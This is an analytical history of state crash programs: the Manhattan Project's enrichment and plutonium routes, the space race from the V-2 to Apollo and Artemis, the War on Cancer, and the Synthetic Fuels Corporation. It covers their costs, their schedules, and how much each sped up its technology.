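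Gaseous diffusion pumps a corrosive uranium gas through a porous barrier. The lighter molecules move about 0.4% faster on average, so slightly more of them get through. Each pass gains so little that the plant has to repeat the process thousands of times. The barrier needed millions of microscopic holes per square inch and had to resist corrosion. When officials approved a full-scale plant, the Columbia group developing the method had not yet produced any uranium-235.

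Thermal diffusion puts liquid uranium hexafluoride between a hot pipe and a cold one. The lighter isotope collects near the hot pipe and rises. The government's uranium committee considered this method in 1940 and decided it was not worth pursuing, but the physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it, later for the Navy.

The fourth route avoided isotope separation. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into neptunium and then plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified in early 1941. Plutonium also splits readily, and because it is a different element, chemists can separate it from uranium. Making it in quantity required a nuclear reactor, then called a pile.

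A reactor can run on natural uranium if something slows the neutrons down. Reed explains that a slow neutron is over 200 times more likely to split a uranium-235 nucleus than to be absorbed by a uranium-238 nucleus. Only one atom in 140 is uranium-235, but slow neutrons still cause fission at least 1.4 times as often as uranium-238 absorbs them (200 ÷ 140). Fermi's group slowed the neutrons with graphite. On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, their pile of 385 tons of graphite and about 46 tons of uranium and uranium oxide produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, at a power of half a watt.

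### Factories before proof

The Army had taken over construction that summer, through the Manhattan Engineer District. General Leslie Groves, who had supervised the building of the Pentagon, took command of the whole effort in September. Within two days he moved to acquire the Tennessee site that his predecessor had hesitated to buy, and obtained a higher priority for scarce materials.

In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders recommended pursuing four methods at once because they could not tell which was best. One was the centrifuge, which spins a gas so fast that the heavier isotope moves outward. Many scientists had thought it the most promising, and it had received much of the early money. But the test machines kept breaking, and in November Groves and his advisers canceled it. They took the other three methods, gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and reactors, directly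 to full scale without pilot plants. Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works on 1 December, the day before Fermi's pile ran. DuPont had warned that mass production would not come before 1945 even under the best conditions, and that it thought the odds of success were low. Roosevelt approved the program on 28 December.

Skipping the pilot plants meant engineers had to settle the plant designs before the research was finished, and the completed plants shut down repeatedly during trial runs.

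| Route | Full-scale plant approved | Cost to the end of 1945 | Main wartime result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | Late 1942 | $478 million | Final enrichment of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Gaseous diffusion | Late 1942 | $512 million | Partly enriched uranium for the electromagnetic plant |
| Thermal diffusion | 1944 | $16 million | Slightly enriched uranium for the other separation plants |
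| Plutonium from reactors | Late 1942 | $390 million | Plutonium for the first test and the Nagasaki bomb |

The cost figures come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The first three plants were at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the plutonium works were at Hanford, Washington.

The project first treated the separation methods as alternatives but ended up using them in sequence. Thermal diffusion was useful only for the first small step in enrichment, so Groves approved a plant for it in 1944 to supply the other plants with slightly enriched uranium. In 1945, gaseous diffusion enriched the uranium further, and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. This combination was largely improvised, and it would have been impossible if the project had backed a single method.

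The MAUD Committee recommended a single method, gaseous diffusion, which cost about 25 times the estimate and could not have supplied a finished bomb by August 1945 without the electromagnetic plant. If the American program had backed only its early favorite, the centrifuge, it would have done even worse. The case for parallel approaches is unusually strong here because capable committees kept choosing the wrong method.

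The project also spent $27 million on plants to make heavy water as a backup for graphite in reactors. The graphite worked, so the project hardly used the heavy water.

Reactors developed quickly. A pilot reactor at Oak Ridge started in November 1943, despite an earlier recommendation to skip that stage. The first Hanford reactor started on 26 September 1944 but soon failed because xenon, a fission product, absorbed too many neutrons. Extra fuel solved the problem, and in February 1945 the reactor reached its full power of 250 million watts, 500 million times the power of Fermi's first run 26 months earlier.

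### The plutonium crisis

The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, originally planned to use the same method for both materials. A gun inside the bomb would fire one piece of the material into another, and together the two pieces would exceed the critical mass.

In April 1944 Emilio Segrè's group at the laboratory reported that this method would not work for plutonium made in a reactor. Such plutonium contained a second isotope whose nuclei often split spontaneously, releasing neutrons. These would start a chain reaction before the two pieces had come fully together, and the bomb would fizzle. At the time, thousands of workers were building the Hanford plants to make that plutonium.

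Los Alamos abandoned the gun design for plutonium and reorganized around a little-known alternative, implosion, which uses explosives to compress the plutonium from all sides. Fehner and Gosling note in *The Manhattan Project* (2012) that the laboratory trusted the uranium gun enough to use it without a full test, but thought the plutonium bomb had to be tested first.

The pilot reactor may have saved the plutonium bomb by supplying reactor-made plutonium for study months before Hanford started. Without that plutonium, Los Alamos would probably not have found the problem until Hanford's first shipments arrived in February 1945.

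Implosion was still difficult. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves reported that scientific difficulties had ended hopes of having an implosion bomb by late spring 1945. He expected the first uranium bomb about 1 August and a second only by the end of the year. If implosion had failed, Hanford would have contributed nothing to the war, and the United States would have had only one bomb for months.

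The test, called Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 and released energy equivalent to about 21,000 tons of TNT. The United States dropped the untested uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. The two bombs killed more than 100,000 people.

### Where the money went

The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. The more familiar figure of $2.2 billion also covers 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, which puts peak-year spending at 0.4% of GDP. Actual spending from 1942 to 1944 was about $1.3 billion, nearly nine times an early estimate of about $148 million. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding, although they knew almost nothing about the project.

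In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) calculates that about 80% of the money went to plants for making bomb material. Los Alamos received 4%, and other research and development another 4%. He concludes that the project was arguably more industrial production than scientific research. This describes the spending fairly, but the small research budget paid for work on problems that could have made the plants useless, such as the plutonium crisis.

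Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but many more people worked on the bomb in total because turnover was high. At Hanford, an average of 20% of the construction workforce left each month, some because of illness or poor conditions. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250.

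Even so, the bomb was a small part of American war spending, at a little under 1%. The country spent about three times as much on tanks.

### Why Germany gave up

Germany had an early lead. Its scientists had discovered fission, and its army was organizing uranium research within weeks of the invasion of Poland. By 1941 Werner Heisenberg, the program's best-known physicist, had concluded that a bomb was feasible in principle but many years away, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016). The government accepted this view. The army decided to cut the program's funding in December 1941, and in June 1942 Heisenberg told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that Germany had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. The Americans had no proven way either, but they were about to build three enrichment plants.

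German research continued on a small scale, mainly on reactors. Reed counts about 90 experimental and production piles in six countries between 1939 and the end of 1946, some 60 of them American and 20 German. No German pile sustained a chain reaction. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in graphite and mistakenly ruled out graphite as a moderator, probably because his sample was impure. The Germans therefore depended on heavy water from Norway, where Allied bombing and sabotage repeatedly interrupted the supply. Two rival groups also divided the scarce materials. Heisenberg kept using uranium plates until late 1944, although the other group had got better results with cubes in 1943.

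These mistakes probably did not decide the outcome. Better graphite might have given Germany a working reactor, but to make bombs Germany would still have needed to build something like Hanford while Allied aircraft were attacking its industry. Wellerstein similarly argues that Germany's failure to reach the industrial stage mattered more than any gap in its physics. Heisenberg's forecast was reasonable for Germany, even though the United States had a bomb ready before the war ended.

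The Allies did not learn how little progress Germany had made toward a bomb until late 1944, when an intelligence mission examined captured papers in Strasbourg. By the end of that year, the United States had spent about two-thirds of the project's total cost through 1945. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the Trinity test.

According to *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (2026), the Manhattan Project's leaders never planned to stop if Germany lost before the bomb was ready. Around March 1944, Groves reportedly told senior members of the project that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, which appalled many of the scientists. The MAUD Committee had argued in 1941 that the effort to build a bomb would not be wasted if the war ended first, because no country would want to be without such a weapon.

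### When a bomb would have come without the war

No other country provides a clean comparison with peacetime, because the war or the American project affected all of them.

| Country | First self-sustaining reactor | What complicates the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| France | None during the war | Early leader in 1939, but occupied in June 1940 |
| Germany | None during the war | Bombing, shortages and low priority |
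| Britain | None during the war | Lacked resources and sent its scientists to America |
| Japan | None during the war | Built cyclotrons, but shortages kept the bomb a low priority |
| Canada | September 1945 | Had help from British and French scientists |
| Soviet Union | December 1946 | Copied an American reactor through espionage |

Someone would probably have built a reactor fairly soon even without the war. Groups in Paris, London and New York were all testing uranium for chain reactions by the summer of 1939, and Fermi's early experiments cost only thousands of dollars. Someone interested in nuclear power might well have had a working reactor by the middle or late 1940s, so the war perhaps brought the reactor forward by only a few years.

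The bomb, by contrast, had cost about 27 times the entire federal science budget for 1940 by the end of 1945, and it had no civilian customers. A government would have spent that much on an unproven weapon only if it feared a rival.

The Soviet Union and Britain were the next countries to build a bomb, and both already knew that one could work. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, less than three years after starting its first reactor, which was about as long as the United States had taken. The Soviet project employed an estimated 600,000 people and had stolen American designs. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, with the help of scientists who had worked at Los Alamos.

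A peacetime program without that knowledge might have taken six to ten years. If some government had started one between 1944 and 1950, the first bomb would have arrived between 1950 and 1960, so the war would have saved roughly 5 to 15 years. That is a speedup by a factor of about 1.7 to 3.2 measured from the discovery of fission, or about 2 to 5 measured from Roosevelt's instructions to Bush in October 1941.

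These figures depend heavily on what "without the war" means. If Hitler had continued to rearm but had not invaded Poland, fear of a German bomb might have led to a large program almost as early. In a calmer world, governments might have waited much longer to build the bomb than these dates suggest.

The bomb also differs from radar, penicillin and synthetic rubber in that less was known about it when the war began. Fission had been discovered in peacetime, but nobody had shown that a chain reaction was possible, so a bomb could not yet be built. Wartime governments paid for that demonstration as well as for the factories.

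## From Sputnik to the Moon landing, 1957 to 1972

After 1945 the Soviet Union wanted an atomic bomb and a way to deliver it to the United States. The long-range rocket it built for that purpose put the first artificial satellite into orbit in October 1957. That rocket, and the ones that later carried Americans to the Moon, grew out of a German weapon of the Second World War.

### The V-2

The American physicist Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fueled rocket in 1926, and it rose about 12 metres. The German Army began paying for liquid-fueled rocket research in the early 1930s, and its engineers, led by Wernher von Braun, first flew the V-2 successfully in October 1942. The finished missile carried a one-tonne warhead about 320 kilometres, and nothing could stop it in flight.

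Germany fired roughly 3,000 V-2 rockets from September 1944. They delivered about 3,000 tonnes of warheads, less than British bombers dropped on Dortmund in one day in March 1945. The missiles killed an estimated 5,000 to 9,000 people, and at least 10,000 prisoners died in the factory and camps that produced them. The program cost about half a billion dollars, roughly a quarter as much as the Manhattan Project. It met its technical goal, but such an expensive and inaccurate rocket made little military sense until it could carry a nuclear warhead.

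Von Braun and more than a hundred of his colleagues went to work for the US Army after the war. The Soviet Union captured V-2 parts and other engineers, and by 1948 it was flying copies of the rocket.

### What Sputnik changed

Sputnik weighed only 84 kilograms, but its rocket, the R-7, could lift much more because Sergei Korolev had designed it to carry a heavy hydrogen bomb between continents. The United States and the Soviet Union had both announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, which began in July 1957. The satellite was therefore planned before the crisis in the United States, which followed its launch.

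Von Braun's team could probably have launched the first satellite. In September 1956 it launched a rocket that might have put a small satellite into orbit if the final stage had been live instead of a dummy. But President Eisenhower's administration had given the job to a separate project, Vanguard. The Vanguard rocket failed on live television on 6 December 1957, which alarmed the public, according to *Moonshot*, by the economists Kantor and Whalley (2023). Von Braun had received permission a month before that failure to attempt a launch, and his team put the satellite Explorer 1 into orbit after 84 days of work. It could work that fast because most of the rocket already existed.

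The US government then spent heavily on missiles, research and schools. In January 1958, Eisenhower asked Congress for more than $1 billion in extra defense money. The Navy moved up its schedule for the submarine-launched Polaris missile by about three years, partly by accepting a shorter range. Congress created NASA, the civilian space agency, that July. In September it passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided roughly $1 billion over four years for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million to $134 million in a year.

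Some of these plans were older than Sputnik. High school science had focused on everyday matters such as nutrition and how appliances work, according to the magazine Astronomy, and scientists were already asking for more teaching about experiments and data. One group had begun writing a new physics course in 1956. Sputnik brought such reforms far more money.

### What waited for Kennedy

Sputnik did not lead directly to a Moon program. NASA's 1959 long-range plan put a landing after 1970, and Eisenhower declined to pay for one. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress funded Apollo only after the Soviet Union launched the first human, Yuri Gagarin, into space in April 1961. The failed American-backed invasion of Cuba followed within days.

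President Kennedy asked his advisers for a space goal that the United States could reach first. Von Braun replied that the Soviets might win a race to build a space station or send a crew around the Moon. The United States had a better chance with a landing, because it needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so both countries would have to build one. On 25 May 1961, when Americans had spent a total of 15 minutes in space, Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade.

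Work on several parts of the program had already begun under Eisenhower, including the huge F-1 engine, the first Saturn rockets and hydrogen-fueled upper stages. But nobody had brought two spacecraft together in orbit, and nobody knew for certain that the Moon's surface would support a lander.

### Leaving the heavy ship in orbit

NASA considered three ways of reaching the Moon. A giant rocket called Nova could send a whole spacecraft to land there and fly home. Two smaller rockets could launch parts of that spacecraft for assembly in Earth orbit. Or one rocket could send two craft to lunar orbit, where the main ship would wait while a small lander went down and came back.

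The last plan, lunar orbit rendezvous, saved a great deal of mass. The rocket equation gives the fuel needed for any maneuver:

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

Landing from lunar orbit and climbing back takes a total change in speed of about 4 kilometres a second. The exhaust of Apollo's engines left at about 3.05 kilometres a second, so every tonne that makes the round trip to the surface has to start as about 3.7 tonnes in lunar orbit, including propellant.

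Apollo 11's main ship weighed about 17 tonnes in lunar orbit, including its fuel for the trip home. Landing that ship on the Moon and returning it to lunar orbit would have required starting with about 63 tonnes there, not counting the larger tanks and landing legs. Apollo 11 used a separate 15-tonne lander and reached lunar orbit with a total of about 32 tonnes.

John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, had pressed for the idea for more than a year. Many colleagues disliked it because a crew that failed to rendezvous near the Moon could not be rescued. Von Braun's own staff preferred assembly in Earth orbit, but in June 1962 he backed Houbolt's plan as the best chance of meeting the deadline. NASA announced the plan in July, though Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, still objected.

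Choosing lunar orbit rendezvous meant that a single Saturn V, the largest rocket then planned apart from Nova, could launch each mission. It also committed NASA to a maneuver that no American crew would perform even in Earth orbit until December 1965. Assembly in Earth orbit might have left more equipment for later projects, such as a space station, but that mattered less because NASA had a deadline to meet.

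### Testing the whole rocket at once

In 1963 an internal NASA review put the odds of a Moon landing by the end of the decade at about one in ten and expected a first attempt in late 1971. Von Braun's engineers planned to fly the Saturn V's first stage with dummy upper stages, then add the real ones over several launches. George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, ordered them to fly all three stages, with a spacecraft on top, from the first launch. The Air Force had tested its Minuteman missile in the same way, with all its stages working from the first flight.

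If an early stage failed, NASA would lose an entire rocket and learn nothing about the later stages, but if everything worked, it would save several launches and many months. The engineers could take this risk partly because they tested the stages thoroughly on the ground, firing every first stage on a test stand before sending it to the launch site.

The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two second-stage engines stopped early and the third stage would not restart in orbit. Engineers traced the faults and tested their remedies on the ground, and NASA put a crew on the third Saturn V.

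### The Apollo 1 fire

Haste had already contributed to the deaths of three astronauts, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee. On 27 January 1967 they were rehearsing a countdown in the first Apollo spacecraft due to carry a crew when a fire broke out, probably from faulty wiring. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely, and the fire spread through nylon netting and Velcro. The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut.

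The spacecraft had reached the launch site with 113 significant planned changes unfinished, and NASA ordered 623 more after delivery. The program's stages overlapped so much that technicians were still altering the spacecraft's wiring while astronauts were using it. In late 1965 the program's director had also criticized the contractor, North American Aviation, for late and poor work.

Haste only partly explains the fire. NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier spacecraft without a fatal fire, and it did not class the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel.

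The redesigned spacecraft had far fewer flammable materials and a hatch that opened outward within seconds. On the launch pad, its cabin held a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. NASA flew no crews for 20 months, but the fire probably delayed the landing by much less than that, because the Saturn V was not ready until late 1967 and the lander did not carry a crew until March 1969.

### Apollo 8

By August 1968 the lunar lander was behind schedule. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft program, suggested sending the main spacecraft to lunar orbit without it. The CIA had also warned that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon. Apollo 8 left Earth on 21 December, only two months after the redesigned spacecraft first carried a crew, and circled the Moon ten times.

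Apollo 8 let NASA test navigation and communications at the Moon before the delayed lander was ready. But the crew had only one main engine and no lander to shelter in. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the astronauts survived by using the lander's air, power and engine. The same accident on the way to the Moon would have killed the Apollo 8 crew.

Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, a little over eight years after Kennedy's speech.

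### Money and people

Funding for Apollo peaked three years before the landing.

| Fiscal year (from July of the previous year) | Apollo funding, $ billions | Event in that fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.001 | Kennedy's speech |
| 1962 | 0.16 | |
| 1963 | 0.62 | Choice of lunar orbit rendezvous |
| 1964 | 2.27 | Decision to test the whole Saturn V at once |
| 1965 | 2.61 | |
| 1966 | 2.97 | |
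| 1967 | 2.92 | Apollo 1 fire |
| 1968 | 2.56 | First Saturn V flight |
| 1969 | 2.03 | Apollo 8 |
| 1970 | 1.69 | First landing |
| 1971 | 0.91 | |
| 1972 | 0.60 | |
| 1973 | 0.08 | Last landing |

The Apollo program cost $19.4 billion, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars. The Congressional Research Service lists the Saturn V rocket as the largest item, at $6.4 billion, followed by the command and service module at $3.7 billion and the lunar lander at $2.2 billion.

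NASA's share of federal spending rose from 0.9% in 1961 to 4.4% in 1966. The number of people working for it, including contractors' employees, rose from about 41,000 in 1960 to 411,000 in 1965, according to Kantor and Whalley. Nine in ten of them worked for private contractors. NASA's first administrator had wanted to avoid a large government payroll and hoped that contracts would strengthen the aerospace industry.

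### The Soviet N1

The Soviet Union did not approve a landing program until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. Its giant rocket, the N1, flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972, and every flight failed before the first stage had finished burning. The July 1969 launch destroyed the pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. The government halted the project in 1974.

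NASA could settle disputes such as the one over lunar orbit rendezvous, but no Soviet agency had comparable authority over the rival design bureaus. Korolev fell out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, over which fuel to use, and Glushko refused to build the engines. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who had mostly made aircraft engines. A third designer, Vladimir Chelomei, had a separate program to fly cosmonauts around the Moon.

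Kuznetsov's engines were much smaller than the F-1, so the N1's first stage needed 30 of them, while the Saturn V's had five F-1s. If each engine has a 99% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all of them work is 95% for five engines (0.99^5) and 74% for 30 (0.99^30). The N1 could fly with a few engines shut down, but an exploding engine could wreck its neighbors, and on the first flight the control system wrongly shut down the whole stage.

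Like Mueller, the Soviet engineers flew the entire rocket from the first launch, but they had no stand on which to fire the complete first stage. They also could not fire each engine before using it, because some of its valves worked only once, so they tested a sample from each batch and flew the rest. Problems that NASA would have found on the ground therefore appeared in flight.

The effect of divided authority is hard to isolate because the Soviet program also started later and had less money, and Korolev died in 1966. The lack of ground testing is easier to connect with the failures.

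### The guidance computer

Apollo needed a computer small enough to fit in a spacecraft. In 1962 engineers at MIT decided to build it from integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one silicon chip. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild had invented integrated circuits in 1958 and 1959, but the chips were expensive and few customers trusted them. The final version of the computer weighed about 32 kilograms and used roughly 2,800 chips.

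By one common estimate, Apollo used 60% of the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1963. The Minuteman II missile soon became a larger customer. The average price of a chip fell from about $50 in 1962, when the government bought essentially all of them, to $2.33 in 1968, when the military bought 37%. Apollo's strict testing also gave manufacturers practice in making reliable chips.

The space program did not invent the integrated circuit, and the Minuteman missile program would have created a large market for it anyway. Apollo probably brought cheap chips forward by a year or two at most, though that is a guess.

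### Did the spending raise growth?

Advocates of new "moonshots" often claim that the space race paid for itself through new technology. This is hard to test by looking at where NASA spent money, because NASA chose companies and places that were already good at relevant work and might have grown anyway.

Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the technologies that a space program needed, independently of NASA's own choices. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in each county already specialized in those technologies. Using data on large urban counties from 1947 to 1992, they compared how these industries and others changed once the space race began.

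The two economists told the American Economic Association that employment, output and capital in the favored industries grew by 35% to 50% relative to other industries (*Technological spillovers*, 2025). But the growth did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighboring counties, and the companies did not become noticeably more productive. Kantor said the space race "just sped up the development of" existing ideas.

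They also calculated a fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each dollar of spending. The 2023 version put it at 1.6, about the same as for other government spending. The published version, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), found "only modest" economic effects. Its multiplier was about 0.3, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general, according to Florida State University (2026). Such a large revision suggests that the exact number is uncertain. The finding of no productivity gains is better supported, since it appears in both versions.

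Their method could still miss some benefits. Cheaper chips helped buyers everywhere, so this benefit would not show up as a difference between counties. The 2023 version notes that its spillover estimates are probably too low, because they leave out university research, NASA's own laboratories, other countries and everything outside manufacturing. The study is good evidence against a local boom in innovation, but weaker evidence against economy-wide benefits.

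### After the last landing

In 1968, before anyone had landed on the Moon, NASA decided to stop making Saturn V rockets, and in 1970 it canceled three planned landings. Apollo 17 left the Moon in December 1972. Nobody went back until April 2026, when four astronauts flew past the Moon on Artemis II.

Artemis, the current American lunar program, dates from 2017. Its planned landing has slipped from 2024 to 2025, then 2026, then 2027, according to IFLScience's *Artemis III has already been pushed back to late 2027*. In February 2026 NASA moved the landing from Artemis III to Artemis IV, planned for 2028, and made Artemis III a test in Earth orbit. The test resembles Apollo 9, which tried out the lander in Earth orbit in 1969.

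Even the new schedule is uncertain. *NASA workforce memo details Artemis III launch delays* (Bower, 2026) reported a three-month setback in September. A month later, officials said Artemis III was on track for mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). NASA is backing landers from both SpaceX and Blue Origin and will not choose between them until tests show which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*. *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* reports that NASA's inspector general has concluded the lunar spacesuit may not be ready until 2031, although its maker, Axiom, still expects it to be ready for a 2028 landing.

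Artemis also has a rival in China. *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA* (Cowing, 2026) contains a September memo in which the agency's administrator warned that China might otherwise have denied the United States access to the best sites on the Moon. But NASA now receives well under 1% of federal spending, and Congress has repeatedly let landing dates pass. Artemis's goal is also harder than Apollo's, because NASA wants to build a base near the lunar south pole.

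### How much sooner

The American alarm over Sputnik did not speed up the first satellite, because Sputnik was the first satellite. The Moon landing, however, would probably have come later without the alarm. NASA's 1959 plan suggests a date after 1970 even if the agency had received the money it hoped for, which Eisenhower was unwilling to provide.

If a less hurried program would have landed people on the Moon between 1980 and 2000, the race saved roughly 10 to 30 years. Counting from Kennedy's speech, the slower program would have taken about 2.3 to 4.7 times as long. The later date seems plausible because Artemis will have taken 11 years if it lands people in 2028, even with the benefit of what was learned from Apollo. Without a race, governments might also have decided that robotic probes were enough and never sent anyone.

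## Crash programs that failed, 1971 to 2016

The Moon landing persuaded many Americans that the same approach would work on other problems. In December 1969, five months after Apollo 11, a committee backed by the philanthropist Mary Lasker ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. The committee quoted the cancer specialist Sidney Farber, who thought the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had gone into Apollo. It suggested conquering the disease by the country's 200th birthday in 1976.

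### The War on Cancer

The urgency behind the American cancer program of 1971 came from campaigners and from rivalry between President Nixon and Senator Edward Kennedy, who both wanted the credit. There was no sudden crisis. Cancer killed about 330,000 Americans a year, and the number had been rising slowly for decades. In January 1971 Nixon asked for an extra $100 million and an effort like the ones that had split the atom and reached the Moon. The National Cancer Act, which he signed that December, authorized about $1.6 billion over three years. The National Cancer Institute's annual budget rose from about $230 million in 1971 to $1 billion in 1980, roughly doubling after inflation.

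Doctors learned to cure a few cancers, such as most testicular cancers, but the overall cancer death rate, adjusted for the aging of the population, rose from about 199 per 100,000 people in 1971 to 215 in 1991. It did not return to its 1971 level until about 2000. The statistician John Bailar argued in 1986 that the country was losing the war on cancer, and wanted more of the money to go to prevention.

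The main problem was that nobody in 1971 knew how a normal cell becomes cancerous. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared an all-out search for a cure to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. The National Cancer Institute had put a good deal of money into the theory that viruses cause many human cancers, but viruses turned out to cause only a minority of them.

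Defenders of the program reply that its basic research proved useful later. In 1976 Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and their colleagues showed that a virus that causes tumors in chickens had picked up its cancer gene from normal chicken cells. This suggested that cancers arise when a cell's own genes go wrong, and chemists could then look for drugs that block the faulty proteins those genes produce. One of the first was imatinib, which US regulators approved for chronic myeloid leukemia in 2001. Five-year survival with that disease rose from about 22% in the mid-1970s to about 70%. By 2022 the overall cancer death rate was about a third below its 1991 peak.

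This is a good defense of the spending, but not of the promise of a cure by 1976. It also probably overstates the laboratories' contribution, because a large part of the fall in deaths came from people giving up smoking.

### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

The next program did begin with a shock: in December 1978 the revolution in Iran halted the country's oil exports. According to *Fueled by Crisis* (Breetz 2013), world supply in early 1979 was only about 5% below normal, but panicking drivers kept their tanks full. By the summer the United States had gas lines, truckers' strikes and some violence.

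Synthetic fuels are substitutes for ordinary oil and gas, made mostly from coal or shale, a rock that yields oil when heated. Germany had made fuel from coal during the Second World War, and South Africa was doing so in 1979. But the American program involved much larger plants and several processes that nobody had used commercially.

Breetz traces how the targets for synthetic fuels grew. As late as May 1978, President Carter was holding down spending on them. Then a House committee took up a $2 billion program to make 500,000 barrels a day, a figure two staff members had chosen because it was about what the armed forces used. The majority leader raised this to $3 billion and 2 million barrels a day by 1990, although Congress's researchers estimated that even large subsidies could produce no more than 100,000 to 200,000 barrels a day by then. The Senate considered $5 billion. On 15 July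 1979, Carter proposed spending $88 billion to replace 2.5 million barrels a day by 1990. His staff did much of the economic analysis after he announced the plan.

Breetz calls this process "bidding up". When the public is alarmed, the President and the two houses of Congress compete to look bold, and each proposal has to outdo the last. Breetz found no group that had asked for a program this large, although industry lobbying is the usual explanation for extravagant programs. Oil companies and environmentalists opposed it, and coal companies had doubts. All three backed a smaller bill in the hope of stopping the bigger one, and their support helped make the goal look sensible. Carter also favored an expensive program because it gave Congress a reason to pass the tax he wanted on oil companies' windfall profits.

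Famous successes also shaped the debate. Carter's domestic policy chief, Stuart Eizenstat, asked in May 1979 for a plan for a "Manhattan-type project" on energy. Vice President Walter Mondale cited the atomic bomb, synthetic rubber and Apollo as proof that the country could do it, but nobody seems to have asked how many similar efforts had failed.

Carter signed the Energy Security Act on 30 June 1980. *A Billion Here A Billion There* (1980) quotes its targets as at least 500,000 barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. The act created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to subsidize private plants, with just under $20 billion at first and the rest of a planned $88 billion later. Hans Landsberg, an economist who reviewed the program in the magazine Resources, estimated that a single plant making 50,000 barrels a day would cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion and use 7 million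 tons of coal a year. Nobody had yet built a plant of that kind, and the 1987 target required ten within seven years.

#### How cheap oil removed the demand

The corporation worked mainly through loan guarantees and price guarantees. Under a price guarantee, the government pays a producer the difference between the market price and an agreed one. Union Oil's shale plant in Colorado had a guarantee of $42.50 a barrel from an earlier program. At that level, the government pays $7.50 a barrel when oil sells for $35, and $27.50 if the price drops to $15. For 500,000 barrels a day, the annual bill would rise from about $1.4 billion to $5 billion, for fuel the country could now buy cheaply elsewhere.

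Oil prices peaked in early 1981. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that sponsors dropped their projects because oil had become plentiful and prices had started to fall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Shale*. A recession and energy conservation had cut demand. Costs were also rising. On 2 May 1982, after spending more than $1 billion, Exxon abandoned the Colony shale project in Colorado and laid off 2,200 workers. Landsberg and Michael Coda reported in *Resources* (1983) that the plant's estimated cost had more than doubled from $3.5 billion, which would have put the cost of its oil at about $100 a barrel.

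The corporation was slow to start, and its board did not have a quorum until October 1981. Landsberg and Coda thought the delay might have been lucky, because a faster start might have forced the government to choose between paying off the guarantees on half-built plants and subsidizing them further.

#### How production targets crowded out research

Some people had argued in 1980 for a different goal, which they called "information and insurance". The government would have paid for plants of many types, each large enough to reveal its engineering, safety and environmental problems but too small to affect the oil supply. Opponents replied that such a modest program would not impress OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel.

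Landsberg thought the production targets distorted the whole effort. An experimental plant that taught engineers a great deal but made little fuel would have contributed almost nothing to a target of 500,000 barrels. The corporation's managers saw themselves as investment bankers, so they screened applicants for creditworthiness and paid less attention to what a project might teach. Congress did not drop the 1987 target until late 1984.

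The program produced far less fuel than planned. Of 34 proposals for shale projects, the corporation gave preliminary approval to three, and none of them received any money. Union Oil's plant reportedly produced 4.6 million barrels from 1985 to 1990, an average of at most about 2,500 a day, which was a quarter of what it was supposed to make. The largest surviving project was the Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas. Its private owners defaulted on a $1.5 billion loan that the Department of Energy had guaranteed, and the government took over the plant. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the plant was making 148 million cubic feet of gas a day in 1990. This is equivalent to about 25,000 barrels of oil a day, or 5% of the 1987 target.

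Congress took back $7.2 billion from the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1984 and then voted to abolish it. The corporation closed on 18 April 1986 (EBSCO, *Synthetic Fuels Corporation*). *The Energy Innovation System* (Newell, 2011) shows that the Department of Energy's research spending also fell after peaking in 1979, and was still only about half as high, after inflation, some thirty years later.

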